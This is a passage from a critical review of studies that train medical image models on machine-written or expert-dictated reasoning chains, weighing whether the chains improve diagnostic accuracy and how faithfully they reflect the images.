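The comparison with CheXagent, an earlier chest X-ray model trained on about seven times as many examples, is more informative. Fan and colleagues describe the two models as comparable on diagnosis and on change over time. ChestX-Reasoner was clearly ahead only when it had to list abnormalities without being given options, scoring 0.621 against CheXagent's 0.529 on a measure of how closely the list matches the reference. Yet CheXagent's RadRScore was close to zero, so a model can evidently reach this level of diagnostic accuracy while writing almost no usable reasoning.

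Fan and colleagues also trained versions of their model with parts of the training process left out. Reinforcement learning on answers alone, without fine-tuning, left RadRScore at 0.343, about where it began, and gave an accuracy of 47.1%. Fine-tuning on the chains alone gave a RadRScore of 0.423 and an accuracy of 56.6%. When they added the answer-only examples to the fine-tuning, accuracy improved by 19.9% and reasoning by only 5%, so most of the accuracy gain at this step came from examples that contained no reasoning.

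Adding the process reward to the rest of the training raised RadRScore only slightly, from 0.512 to 0.525. Factuality makes up a third of that score, so the model was partly scored on what the reward had trained it to improve. If the entire gain came from factuality, factuality rose by about four percentage points. Fan and colleagues call process rewards "critical", which seems too strong for an effect of this size, though they report that accuracy also improved.

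None of these versions was fine-tuned on the answers alone. Fan and colleagues say that such training made the model overfit to answer patterns and lose its ability to reason, but they don't report how accurate that model was. Their experiments therefore can't show whether learning from the chains made the answers more accurate.

### DiagCoT and the teacher with the finished report

ChestX-Reasoner produces reasoning chains that address one question at a time. *Teaching AI Stepwise Diagnostic Reasoning with Report-Guided Chain-of-Thought Learning* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces DiagCoT, a system designed to reason through a whole film and then write the report. DiagCoT adapts HuatuoGPT-o1's method of making chains.

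DiagCoT also starts from a seven-billion-parameter model in the Qwen family. In the first stage, Luo and colleagues trained only the component that connects the image encoder to the language model, using about 220,000 X-ray examples paired with reports. After this stage, the model could draft a basic report.

The reasoning chains for the second stage came from a larger teacher model with 32 billion parameters. The teacher receives the film and the radiologist's finished report, writes an analysis of the film, and ends with its own report. If that report is wrong, the program picks one of four instructions at random: try a new line of reasoning, go back to an earlier step, verify the conclusion, or correct specific errors. The retry prompt states that someone has "manually reviewed the reasoning" and found the conclusion false, although the loop is automatic. After three failed attempts, the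 program discards the example.

The teacher then rewrites the surviving chain to sound like natural thought, following instructions to expand the content and use casual transitions such as "hmm", "oh" and "wait". Finally, a 72-billion-parameter model compares each chain with the radiologist's report, and Luo and colleagues keep only the chains it judges consistent.

The report in the teacher model's prompt already contains the diagnosis, so the teacher doesn't have to diagnose the patient, only write an analysis that reaches that diagnosis. The findings in the resulting reasoning chains come from the radiologist, but the teacher generates the order, the links and the apparent hesitations.

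The third stage was reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for using the required format and for writing a report similar to the radiologist's on several standard measures of word overlap. Neither part of the reward scores the content of the chain. Word overlap is also a poor guide to whether a report is right. If the radiologist wrote "there is no pleural effusion" and the model writes "there is a pleural effusion", four of the five words match.

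The main result for report writing is that BLEU-1, roughly the share of the model's words that also occur in the reference, rose from 0.11 to 0.33. Because the reward included BLEU-1, the rise shows that reinforcement learning improved the score it was trained to improve, but it is little evidence of whether the reports became more accurate. The chains contributed to the rise, since BLEU-1 was 0.28 when Luo and colleagues skipped the chain stage but kept the other two.

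Disease classification is a better test, but the paper gives two different results for it. The measure is AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with a disease above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. According to the abstract, DiagCoT raised AUC from 0.52 to 0.76. The average over fourteen labels in the body of the paper is 62.8%, or 0.63, and the fourteen separate figures do average to that. By that figure, the improvement over the starting model is about 0.11, less than half the 0.24 reported in the abstract. CheXagent-2-3b, a version of the earlier chest X-ray model, scored 62.7%.

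For lung lesions, pneumonia and pneumothorax, DiagCoT scored between 50.0% and 50.8%, which is no better than guessing. For oedema, it scored 65.9% in the full table, below ChestX-Reasoner's 69.7%. The paper's text puts DiagCoT ahead on oedema with 71.0%, but that is the table's figure for lung opacity.

Luo and colleagues also trained DiagCoT to draw boxes around signs of pneumonia, using boxes that radiologists had drawn. The usual measure divides the area shared by the model's box and the radiologist's box by the total area they cover. DiagCoT averaged 0.31, and the best of the other models averaged 0.15. If the two boxes are the same size, 0.31 means that slightly less than half of each box overlaps the other, which is enough to direct a doctor to the right part of the lung but not to mark out the abnormality. This training was separate from the chains, which don't come with boxes for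 each finding.

### Pathology reports and a map of medical knowledge

In both systems above, a language model supplies the links between findings and diagnosis from whatever it learned in training. *PathReasoner-R1* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the links from a knowledge graph, a network of medical concepts connected by relations such as "is a key feature of". Its model reads scans of whole tissue slides from cancer patients.

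GPT-4o first extracts findings from the pathologist's report and matches them to nodes in the graph. The known diagnosis is also a node, and a program searches for the shortest path to it from each finding, preferring connections that represent evidence. GPT-4o then puts the paths into words. In one example, a path runs from the basement membrane (a thin layer beneath the surface cells) to invasion, and then to squamous cell carcinoma. GPT-4o writes this as an explanation that tumour cells have broken through the membrane, which is a key feature of the cancer.

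This gives each link a source, which is an improvement, but the search only looks for a route between the findings and a diagnosis that is already known. A well-connected graph may also contain a short route from the same findings to a different diagnosis, which the search doesn't look for. The same example does compare squamous cell carcinoma with adenocarcinoma, on the grounds that adenocarcinoma forms glands and squamous cell carcinoma by definition doesn't. But it concludes in favour of squamous cell carcinoma without mentioning whether this patient's tissue contained glands. A pathologist could confirm the textbook fact without learning anything more about the slide.

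Jiang and colleagues filtered the chains more thoroughly than the X-ray researchers did. They dropped an example if the chain contradicted the answer, if GPT-4o could guess the answer from the question alone, or if GPT-4o could not infer the answer from the chain alone. This left about 22,000 examples, of which they used 2,000 for testing.

Their process reward scores the medical terms, or entities, in the model's output. With $E_p$ for the model's entities and $E_r$ for those in the reference, it is approximately

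$$R_{\text{entity}}=\frac{2\,\bigl(|E_p\cap E_r|+\beta S\bigr)}{|E_p|+|E_r|}.$$

$S$ is the sum of each unmatched model entity's similarity to its nearest reference entity. With $\beta=0$, padding the chain with irrelevant entities lowers the reward, because the denominator grows and the numerator doesn't. Jiang and colleagues set $\beta$ above 0 to allow for synonyms, and got their best results with $\beta=0.5$. At that setting, an extra entity raises the reward whenever its similarity to the nearest reference entity is greater than the current reward, which restores some of the incentive to pad.

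On SlideBench-TCGA, a test of questions about slides, accuracy was 69.2% after reinforcement learning without the entity reward and 74.7% with it. This is a much larger effect than ChestX-Reasoner's process reward had. However, SlideChat, the model that Jiang and colleagues started from, had scored 75.4% on the same test before any of this training. They attribute SlideChat's result to overlap with its training data. These are the accuracies (in percent) on all four slide-level tests:

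| Test | SlideChat, the starting model | After fine-tuning on chains | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlideBench-BCNB | 43.6 | 53.9 | 57.7 |
| SlideBench-TCGA | 75.4 | 68.0 | 74.7 |
| WSI-VQA | 54.8 | 46.4 | 55.9 |
| CPTAC | 48.8 | 69.2 | 75.0 |

Fine-tuning on reasoning chains greatly improved results on two tests and worsened them on the other two, and reinforcement learning roughly reversed the losses. The gains may come as much from the 20,000 new pathology questions and answers as from the reasoning attached to them.

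GPT-4o also graded the chains, giving them 4.87 for coherence and 2.54 for agreement with the reference. If the two scales are alike, the model learned to imitate a pathologist's writing much better than it learned to identify what the pathologist saw.

### Heart ultrasound, and a comparison with and without chains

*EchoSonar-R* (Taratynova, Aly and colleagues, 2026) uses echocardiograms, which are ultrasound videos of the heart taken from several standard angles, or views. The training set had 5,061 examinations with reports. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the reasoning chains without seeing any video. Its prompt contained the correct answer, the report's findings, the list of views, the heart structures a detection program had found in each view, and a guideline-based template of what to assess in each view. Taratynova and colleagues say the model's task was to "reason backward"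 toward the answer.

They ran the comparison that Fan and colleagues left out, fine-tuning one version of the model on targets with reasoning and another on the same targets without it. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of diseased and healthy hearts that the model classifies correctly, so guessing gives 50%. The version trained with reasoning scored 65.1%, and the other scored 65.5%.

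The two versions made different mistakes, though. With reasoning, the model detected 43.4% of abnormalities and correctly ruled out 86.8% of those that were absent, compared with 47.6% and 83.4% without it. Reasoning therefore made the model less likely to report disease, which could be good or bad depending on its use. The difference was large for calcium deposits on the mitral valve, where the model found 71.4% of cases without reasoning and 44.8% with it.

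Reinforcement learning then raised balanced accuracy to 67.4%. The reward depended on the answer, the presence of a marked reasoning section and the length of the output. Outputs under 400 tokens lost points, so the training discouraged short explanations even for cases that didn't need long ones.

Taratynova and colleagues used another language model to grade the finished reasoning chains from 1 to 5. The average was 4.99, with a perfect 5.00 for whether the reasoning refers to specific visual evidence. These scores are hard to reconcile with a balanced accuracy of 67.4%. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the model's response but no video, so it could reward an observation for sounding specific but could not check whether it was true. It gave 4.2 to a different model's analysis of a normal heart, even though ten of the eleven judgements in that analysis were wrong.

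Taratynova and colleagues accept that the reasoning chains barely affect accuracy, but defend them as a way for clinicians to audit the model's stated rationale. The audit would be most useful if the rationale described how the model used the video, but the model learned its rationales from a writer that had never seen a video.

### Published case reports

Case reports in medical journals explain unusual patients to other doctors, so they often include the diagnoses that a doctor considered and rejected, which routine reports seldom record. In *VOLMO*, Qin, Chung and colleagues (2026) collected 913 case reports from ophthalmology journals to train a small model for eye disease.

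A language model extracted nine elements from each report, including the patient's history, the test results, the possible diagnoses with supporting evidence, and the reasons for the treatment. Qin and colleagues turned these into conversations with five stages. Given the history and images, the trained model lists possible diagnoses, chooses the most likely one and justifies it, assesses the severity, recommends treatment, and plans the follow-up. A doctor could at least see which other diagnoses the model listed.

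The model's text on assessment and management was 17–44% more similar to clinicians' documentation than the other models' text was. Similar wording doesn't establish that the plan was right, and Qin and colleagues had only 40 manually curated case reports for evaluation. Their most impressive figure is an average F1 score of 87.4% in screening for twelve eye conditions. F1 combines how many of the cases a model finds with how often its positive results are right. That score comes from an earlier stage of training on about 27,000 labelled images, so it is not evidence about the reasoning chains. Case reports are also biased because their authors write them once they know the diagnosis, and can choose which clues to present and in what order.

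### Errors that this construction can build in

The rule that an omitted finding is normal probably works for a large pneumothorax, which few radiologists would see and not mention. It is less reliable for minor or long-standing abnormalities. Suppose the invented patient has a faint scar that the radiologist saw but left out as irrelevant. If GPT-4o's plan includes scarring, the chain will record it as absent. The filter can't catch the mistake, because it applies the same rule. During reinforcement learning, an attempt that mentions the scar would score lower on factuality than one that denies it, so a model that could detect the scar would be trained not to report it. A clinician is also unlikely to notice the error without searching the whole film.

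A different problem arises when the chain is written with the answer in view, because it then reaches that answer whatever the evidence. One of the four examples Fan and colleagues show is a chest X-ray whose labelled answer has five parts: a widened mediastinum (the central part of the chest), an enlarged heart, lung opacity, oedema and support devices. In GPT-4o's chain, the mediastinum and heart are normal, the lungs have no significant opacity, oedema is unlikely, and the only labelled finding present is a support device, a catheter. The chain still ends with the conclusion, "considering all the findings", that the labelled answer is correct.

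The label may have been wrong, or the report may not have mentioned these findings and GPT-4o treated them as normal. The factuality filter would not have removed the chain in either case, because it compares the chain with the report, not the answer. Jiang and colleagues' consistency check should have removed it. A model trained on such examples learns that an answer doesn't need to follow from the findings before it.

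ChestX-Reasoner's own output for this film has some of the same fault. It describes the heart and mediastinum as normal but chooses the option in which both are enlarged. However, that option was the best match for the opacity, oedema and catheter it reported.

Luo and colleagues give a clearer case from DiagCoT, a film for which the model's answer agrees with the reference on all eight labels. In the chain, however, the mediastinum "looks okay" and the pleural spaces are clear, while the answer includes an enlarged mediastinum and a pleural effusion. The answer also includes consolidation and atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), which the chain never mentions. A doctor who checked the answer against the chain would have had good reason to reject it, even though it matched the reference. These single examples don't show how often this happens, but the researchers chose them to illustrate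 their systems at work.

A teacher model that is given the answer also doesn't need to express real doubt. If the report had diagnosed pneumonia in the invented patient, the same teacher could have presented the increased interstitial markings as a sign of infection. Its reasoning chains would rarely conclude that the film is inconclusive, so a model trained on them has little opportunity to learn when to say so. DiagCoT's "hmm" and "wait" make this worse because they look like uncertainty but come from an instruction about style.

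Some chains describe observations that their writer never made. In another of Fan and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o writes that "upon examination of the image" the heart appears mildly enlarged, and that the ratio of its width to the chest's therefore probably exceeds 0.50. GPT-4o was given the question, the answer and the report, but not the X-ray. ChestX-Reasoner, which was trained on such chains, writes that an enlarged heart shadow confirms an increased ratio, without giving a measurement. EchoSonar-R's chains assign findings to particular views, but the reports are organised by heart structure. The template and the list of detected structures make these assignments plausible, but the writer could not know which view had shown the cardiologist the finding.

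After describing a normal chest, DiagCoT adds, "This matches up with what I've seen in other reports". It may have learned to say this from the teacher, which had a report to compare with. The trained model has only the film, so its reassurance has no basis. Other errors are easier to catch. For the film with the eight labels, DiagCoT places the tip of a breathing tube 35 centimetres above the point where the windpipe divides, and calls this a bit high but acceptable. An adult's windpipe is about a third of that length, so the model probably dropped a decimal point.

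The planning step can also affect what the model writes. When asked whether a patient's oedema had changed between two films, ChestX-Reasoner wrote that it would examine both images for fluid, assess the lung markings, observe the pleural spaces and check the size of the heart. It then concluded that opacity and fluid had increased and the oedema was worse. The answer was right, and the chain scored 0.67 for factuality and a perfect 1 for effectiveness. But apart from the conclusion, the chain only lists planned checks. It reports no findings about the heart, lung markings or pleural spaces that a doctor could compare with the films.

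## Experiments comparing reports, machine-written reasoning and expert-written reasoning

To find out whether reasoning in the training examples improves a model, researchers have to vary the reasoning and keep everything else the same. Taratynova and colleagues did this for heart ultrasound and found no gain in accuracy, but a language model had written the reasoning without access to the videos. Reasoning from experts who describe what they see might teach a model more. For *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) collected such reasoning from radiologists. They then trained copies of one model on the radiologists' reasoning, on ordinary reports or on machine-written reasoning.

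### Radiologists who reasoned aloud

The 501 participants worked in 71 countries. About 44% were staff radiologists, and the rest were trainees (residents or fellows). They read 50,312 chest X-rays in a web browser and explained their reasoning aloud while dragging the cursor over the part they were discussing. The software transcribed their speech and stored the cursor positions. A form reminded them to cover image quality, tubes and other devices, normal and abnormal findings, sources of doubt, changes since earlier X-rays, the diagnosis and any follow-up.

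This produced 103,592 chains with a median length of 117 words. Radiologists spent an average of 6.9 minutes on each, or about 12,000 hours in total, whereas hospitals already have the reports.

The radiologists' reasoning chains include normal findings and doubts that reports often omit. The radiologists named the structures they judged normal, so readers don't have to assume that an unmentioned structure is normal. They also hedged in 84% of chains about poor-quality films and 44% of chains about good ones. But hedging was a weak guide to whether they disagreed with the original report. In only 54% of chains were they either confident and in agreement with the report or hedging and in disagreement.

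The chains are not fully independent of the reports. After about two minutes, the participant could open the original report in a side panel, and at least three quarters of the chains took longer than that. Some of the dictated reasoning may therefore explain a diagnosis the participant had just read. Even so, the chains often differed from the reports, mentioning 83% of the reported pleural effusions but only 37% of the reported pneumonias.

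Sharma and colleagues then compared the dictated chains with machine-written ones on 300 films. They gave GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5 (a medical vision-language model) the films and the same reasoning format. Three staff radiologists who hadn't contributed to the dataset scored every chain from 1 to 5 without knowing its source.

The dictated chains averaged 4.81, compared with 4.14 for GPT 5.2, 4.13 for MedGemma and 3.89 for Claude. The gaps were widest for factuality, which here means not inventing findings, and for naming the correct location, where the dictated chains scored 4.88 and GPT 5.2 scored 3.79.

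The comparison was not quite fair, because the radiologists could consult the report and the models had only the film. The raters may also have been lenient. They gave the dictated chains for abnormal films a perfect average of 5.00 for factuality, but on another 300 films from the dataset, the readers disagreed about a given finding roughly a third of the time.

### One model trained in four ways

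In the training experiment, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned four versions of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a general vision-language model, on the same films with the same settings. One was trained on the original reports, one on chains that GPT 5.2 wrote, one on the dictated chains, and one on the dictated chains with the cursor coordinates. They tested all four on 300 films from each of two other collections, NIH ChestX-ray14 and MIMIC-CXR. Half of the films in each set were normal. The table shows accuracy in percent, with F1 in the last column.

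| Training | All films | NIH | MIMIC | Normal films | Abnormal films | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.3 | 51.0 | 29.7 | 76.3 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Reports | 50.5 | 57.7 | 43.3 | 49.3 | 51.7 | 51.1 |
| Synthetic chains | 25.0 | 28.3 | 21.7 | 33.0 | 17.0 | 18.5 |
| Expert chains | 52.3 | 64.3 | 40.3 | 55.7 | 49.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert chains with coordinates | 62.7 | 66.3 | 59.0 | 71.0 | 54.3 | 59.3 |

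Expert chains alone beat reports by only 1.8 percentage points, and the confidence intervals (48% to 56% for the chains, 46% to 55% for the reports) almost coincide. The chains did better on the NIH films and worse on the MIMIC films, and reports were very slightly ahead on F1. These numbers hardly support Sharma and colleagues' conclusion that chain-of-thought supervision improves classification relative to reports. Both models score close to the 50% that a program would get by calling every film normal, although they find about half of the abnormalities and that program would find none.

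Adding the coordinates had a much larger effect, raising accuracy by 10.4 points. Nearly all of the gain came from the normal MIMIC films, where accuracy rose from 35.3% to 68.7%. Accuracy rose by four points on the abnormal MIMIC films and by two points overall on the NIH films. So the coordinates mainly made the model less likely to report disease in healthy chests from MIMIC. MedGemma scored 58.5% overall without any of this training, and the difference from the best of the four versions was not statistically significant.

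Training on the synthetic chains made the model less accurate than it had been before. This is odd, because the radiologists had rated GPT 5.2's chains fairly well. GPT 5.2 apparently worked from the X-rays alone, so a model trained on its chains would have learned its misreadings along with its reasoning. In ChestX-Reasoner and DiagCoT, by contrast, the language model had the radiologist's report. CheXthought didn't train a model on chains that a language model assembled from the reports, so its experiment can't show whether turning a report into a chain is better than training on the report itself.

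Three radiologists also rated the chains the trained models wrote, and their ratings are hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. On the MIMIC films, the model trained on expert chains without coordinates scored 4.36 for factuality, where a 4 means one minor invented finding, and 4.73 for how well its reasoning supported its findings. Yet the same model got almost two thirds of the normal MIMIC films wrong.

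The program that searched the outputs for disease names may have marked some correct answers wrong. If it didn't, the model's wrong diagnoses often came with reasoning that experienced radiologists found convincing, which would make it harder to catch errors by reading the reasoning.

### Whether the trained models depended on the film

A model could write like a radiologist while making little use of the image. To test for this, Sharma and colleagues blacked out the part of each film that showed the abnormality and counted how often each model still reported it. The version trained with coordinates reported it in 4% of cases, the version trained on expert chains alone in 6%, the starting model in 19.6%, and MedGemma in 47.4%.

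The test left out the models trained on reports and on synthetic chains, so the improvement over the starting model might come from the expert reasoning or from any fine-tuning on chest X-rays. The samples also look small, since every figure for a single disease in the two expert-trained models is 0%, 10% or 20%, which suggests about ten films per disease. Sharma and colleagues don't give how often each model reported the same findings before masking, and a model that misses an effusion on the intact film will also fail to report it on the masked one.

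When Sharma and colleagues asked for an interpretation without supplying a film, all four models in this test invented findings every time. Training on expert-written reasoning evidently doesn't teach a model to detect that the film is missing, perhaps because every training example included one.

The starting model and both expert-trained versions recognised every blurred film as substandard. For low-resolution films, the starting model did so 62% of the time, the version trained on dictated expert reasoning alone 30%, and the version also trained on coordinates 90%. Training on the reasoning alone lowered the rate even though the form had asked the radiologists to comment on image quality.

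Coordinate training did not appear to draw the model's processing towards the regions that radiologists examine. Sharma and colleagues compared saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image influenced the output, with the radiologists' cursor traces. The average correlation was 0.083 without coordinate training and −0.004 with it. Saliency maps are only rough estimates, but these results give no evidence that the model had learned to examine a film as a radiologist does. A clinician who reads "the right costophrenic angle is blunted" in its output shouldn't assume that the angle led the model to its answer.

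Coordinates also helped models that had never trained on them. When Sharma and colleagues described a focused search path in the prompt, the starting model found 70% of the abnormalities it had previously missed completely, compared with 12% when the prompt gave random points. But on normal films that the models had already read correctly, the search paths led them to invent between 0.3 and 1.2 findings each.

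### Expert and synthetic chains for brain scans

In *S-Chain*, Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on brain MRI, where the expert chains made a larger difference. Their model takes a single slice of a scan and classifies the patient as having no, mild or moderate dementia. Three doctors annotated about 12,000 slices in four stages. They drew boxes around the relevant regions, described what was visible, graded the brain shrinkage on standard scales and gave the diagnosis. Le-Duc and colleagues kept only annotations that at least two of the three doctors agreed on.

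They fine-tuned each model once on the diagnosis alone and once on all four stages. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Model | Diagnosis only | Four expert stages | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 45.9 | 59.4 | 13.5 |
| ExGra-Med | 49.4 | 60.4 | 11.0 |
| LLaVA-Med | 46.8 | 55.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 50.5 | 55.0 | 4.5 |
| InternVL2.5 | 50.5 | 53.4 | 2.9 |

The first three are medical models and gained far more than the two general-purpose ones. Even the smaller gain for Qwen2.5-VL is uncertain, because when Le-Duc and colleagues trained it with the chains, they used five times the learning rate and six passes through the data instead of three.

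All of these results come from only nine test patients, out of 64 in the dataset. The nine supplied 1,542 slices, but slices of the same brain look alike, so they are far from independent tests. Each patient accounts for an average of 171 slices, or 11% of the total. A model that went from entirely wrong to entirely right on one such patient would gain as much as ExGra-Med did.

For the synthetic chains, GPT-4.1 received each slice and its correct diagnosis and produced the boxes, descriptions and grades. Its work was often poor. For one slice in which the doctors saw no atrophy, it described a mass in the left frontal region pressing on the brain. When ExGra-Med had trained on these chains, its boxes had an average overlap of only 4.3% with the doctors' boxes, compared with 25.3% after expert training. (This is the same measure of overlap as for DiagCoT's boxes.)

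Expert chains beat synthetic ones by only 4 to 5 points of diagnostic accuracy, but Le-Duc and colleagues put the expert chains' advantage over diagnosis-only training at 10 to 15 points. The synthetic chains must therefore have helped too, perhaps by more than replacing them with expert chains did. Most of the boxes in the synthetic chains were in the wrong place, so at least part of the benefit seems to come from something other than correct reasoning.

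A further experiment with ExGra-Med suggests the same. Le-Duc and colleagues kept the doctors' descriptions and grades but gave each slice the boxes from a different slice. Accuracy fell from 60.4% to 55.4%, still six points above diagnosis-only training. Without any boxes, it fell to 44.4%, five points below diagnosis-only training. They take this as evidence that accurate boxes matter, but wrong boxes were eleven points better than no boxes, and accurate boxes added only another five. The extra tokens or the fixed layout may have helped, or results from nine patients may vary this much by chance.

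### Supplying the correct steps

Le-Duc and colleagues also tested which stage limits diagnostic accuracy. They took the trained ExGra-Med model and replaced some of its steps with the doctors' steps before it answered. Correct boxes raised accuracy by about 2 points, to 62%, while correct boxes and descriptions together raised it to 99%. They conclude that the diagnosis becomes almost trivial once the description is right.

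The boxes had a small effect partly because the model received them as numbers, which were easy for it to ignore. Marking the correct regions on the image itself gave an accuracy of 73%.

The 99% is suspiciously high. Doctors diagnose dementia mainly from a patient's memory, thinking and daily functioning, and the scan only supports the diagnosis. Some people with shrunken brains have no dementia, and some with early dementia have scans that look nearly normal. Even a perfect description of one slice shouldn't reveal the diagnosis 99% of the time, unless the descriptions include information that isn't in the slice.

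The doctors' descriptions may nearly state the label. One of the grading scales depends on three features near the hippocampus, a structure important for memory: the width of a nearby cleft called the choroid fissure, the width of part of a fluid-filled cavity, and the volume of the hippocampus. A score of 1 means that only the fissure has widened, and higher scores add the other two changes. In one example, the doctors' description ends "Only widening of choroid fissure", which is practically the definition of a score of 1, so the grade can be looked up from the description.

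The diagnoses may also come partly from the slices. Le-Duc and colleagues note that slices from one patient can have different labels, and the test set's nine patients add up to eleven when counted by diagnosis, even though dementia is a diagnosis of the whole person. If the doctors labelled each slice by the shrinkage visible in it, the description and the diagnosis record the same judgement. A simple control would be to give the descriptions to a text classifier without any image. If it also reached 99%, the result would reflect the wording of the descriptions and reveal little about how the model uses a scan.

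The gain was much smaller in an experiment with less formulaic descriptions. In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on SLAKE, a set of varied questions about medical images. They gave the models the correct image region and a description written by a stronger model, without training them further. When the models reasoned step by step, accuracy rose by 10 to 18 points, to between 78% and 86%.

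Wu and colleagues studied why step-by-step prompting often worsens models' answers about medical images. Across five sets of medical questions, all seven models they tested had a lower average score when they reasoned first than when they answered directly. They attribute this to perception, since a model that describes a faint finding too early may then reason from its own mistaken description. Supplying the correct region and a description together removed the disadvantage for three of the four models tested this way, which fits that explanation.

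The S-Chain result is still encouraging for checking. If the description practically determines the diagnosis, a doctor who has checked the description has more or less checked the diagnosis too, and most of the model's errors must appear in the descriptions, where a doctor could see them. But the model's boxes are a poor guide to where the doctor should look. At an overlap of 25%, two boxes of equal size share only about 40% of their area.

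### Gains without written reasoning

Training on intermediate steps can improve a model that never writes any reasoning. Fan, Ou and colleagues (2026), a different group from the developers of ChestX-Reasoner, show this with chest X-rays in *Step-CoT*. They divided reading an X-ray into seven multiple-choice questions. The first is whether there is an abnormal density, the next five cover its distribution, pattern, location, shape and effects on nearby structures, and the last is the diagnosis.

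The language model DeepSeek-R1 answered the questions for 10,068 films by reading the radiologists' reports and added a sentence of reasoning to each answer. One physician checked the results. These reasoning chains therefore come from reports, but the models that Fan, Ou and colleagues trained learned to choose an option at each step and did not write out reasons.

Training six existing image models on all seven steps raised their diagnostic accuracy by 3.8 to 9.3 percentage points over training without the intermediate steps. The best of them, BiomedCLIP, went from 69.3% to 73.1%. But 1,019 of the 1,518 test films were normal, so a model that always answered "normal" would score 67.1%. Two of the six models still scored no higher than that after training on all seven steps. Sensitivity, the share of true cases that a model detects, rose by only about 2 points and stayed below 22% for all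 six.

The results on a second collection are more persuasive because every film in it showed a disease, so answering "normal" could not raise a model's score. Without further training, the six models scored 5.2 to 7.3 points higher when they had learned the intermediate steps. Their accuracy was still low, at about 39% or less.

Fan, Ou and colleagues also built their own model, which passes information between steps through a shared memory. Its diagnostic accuracy was 78.3% with the memory and 65.5% without it, which they argue shows the value of carrying evidence from one step to the next. However, removing the memory also lowered accuracy on the first question from 91.8% to 73.7%, even though that question has no earlier answers to draw on. The change must have damaged the network in some more general way, so the drop in diagnostic accuracy isn't good evidence that the diagnosis relied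 on the previous steps. Removing the written questions from the model's input had a smaller effect, lowering diagnostic accuracy to 72.1%.

On 200 films, this model scored 79.8% on diagnosis and clinicians scored 73.1%. The answer key came from DeepSeek-R1's interpretation of another doctor's report, so a clinician could lose marks for disagreeing with that doctor or using a different word for the same shadow. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the model reads films better than clinicians.

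*Think Before You Locate* (Dukre, Kolli and colleagues, 2026) more directly compares training on reasoning with writing it out. The models receive several medical images and have to draw a box around something, such as a nodule that is new since the last scan. A large language model wrote the reasoning chains used for training. It was given the images and the correct box, and was told not to mention that it had been given the box.

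Dukre and colleagues trained one copy of a four-billion-parameter model on the boxes alone and another on the chains and boxes. They also made the chain-trained copy answer without writing a chain. The table gives the average percentage overlap between the model's box and the correct one for some of the eight tasks.

| Task | Trained on boxes only | Trained on chains, writes a chain | Trained on chains, answers at once |
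|---|---|---|---|
| Find a change between aligned scans | 66.8 | 82.9 | 82.2 |
| Find a change between unaligned scans | 66.6 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| Track a structure across images | 58.3 | 64.8 | 55.3 |
| Find the region that a text describes | 72.9 | 69.7 | 66.4 |
| All eight tasks | 71.4 | 75.0 | 72.0 |

The chains improved the overall result by 3.6 points (confidence interval 3.1 to 4.0) but worsened results on three of the eight tasks. The gains were by far the largest in finding changes between scans, but the model did almost as well on those tasks without writing a chain, so it barely needed to write out the reasoning to benefit from the training. In tracking a structure, however, the gain disappeared without the chain. Inserting a chain from a different task lowered the overall overlap by 12 points, which shows that the chains can influence the answers.

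The gains on change detection may also be exaggerated. An earlier model from another group, trained on boxes alone, reached about 83% on both tasks, so Dukre and colleagues' box-only copy may just have trained badly. They acknowledge that their two runs differed in batch size, some optimiser details and the rule for choosing the final version, and that they did each run only once.

### What else changes along with the reasoning

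Adding reasoning to a training example changes several other things too, and these experiments separate the effects only partly or not at all. *OpenMedReason* (2026) reports a 20% average gain in accuracy after training on about 450,000 questions with reasoning drawn mainly from scientific articles. It compares the trained model with the same model before any of this training, so the gain includes whatever the model learned from the new questions and answers.

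The number of facts in each example changes too. A diagnosis-only example for a brain scan contains one label, while the four-stage version adds boxes, descriptions and grades. A model might learn more about brains from these extra labels even if they were presented in a table. Step-CoT's results support this explanation, because its models gained from the labels without producing any prose. If this explanation is right, the reasoning steps are a good way to add more of an expert's knowledge to the training data, but the gain in accuracy is not evidence that the model reasons through them.

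In CheXthought, the expert chains and the reports also differed on what the films showed, so the two versions of the model learned different answers as well as different explanations. The dataset has about two dictated chains but only one report per film, so if Sharma and colleagues used all the chains, the expert-trained versions also had about twice as many training examples. Every model was tested with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, which suited the versions trained on chains better than the one trained on reports.

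The training targets also differ in length. A longer target gives the model more tokens to compute with before it answers, which should help, but it also makes the answer a smaller share of the training loss, which should hurt. The net effect probably varies by task. None of these experiments compares correct chains with equally long chains that are wrong throughout. S-Chain comes closest by shuffling the boxes, but the descriptions and grades that followed them were still correct.

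A cleaner experiment would train three versions of a model on the same films and final diagnoses. The first would also train on the report as written, the second on the same report rearranged into stages, and the third on a staged chain of reasoning of the same length from a different patient with the same diagnosis. If the third version did as well as the second, the model would have gained from the format or from general medical knowledge, not from learning to connect the findings on a particular film to the diagnosis. The reports already exist, so the experiment would take far less work than 12,000 hours of dictation.

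## Scoring the steps with benchmarks and expert graders

Most of the training experiments judged models by their answers. But a model that gets the diagnosis right may still describe the image wrongly, and a clinician who relies on the steps needs to know how often that happens. Some researchers have therefore built tests that score each step against a correct version. RadRScore takes the correct steps from the radiologist's report, so anything the report leaves out is missing from them too. Other researchers get the correct steps by measuring the image.

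### Steps that a program can measure

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *CXReasonBench*, tested 12 vision-language models on chest X-rays this way. Their program, CheXStruct, doesn't use the reports. A segmentation model outlines the heart, lungs and other structures, and CheXStruct then finds landmarks on the outlines, measures the distances between them and applies a clinical threshold. For an enlarged heart, it computes the cardiothoracic ratio:

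$$\text{CTR}=\frac{\text{greatest width of the heart}}{\text{greatest width of the chest}}.$$

A heart counts as enlarged if the ratio of its width to the chest's width is above 0.50. If the invented patient's heart is 1,060 pixels wide and the chest is 2,000, the ratio is 0.53, so the heart is enlarged. A doctor could confirm this with a ruler.

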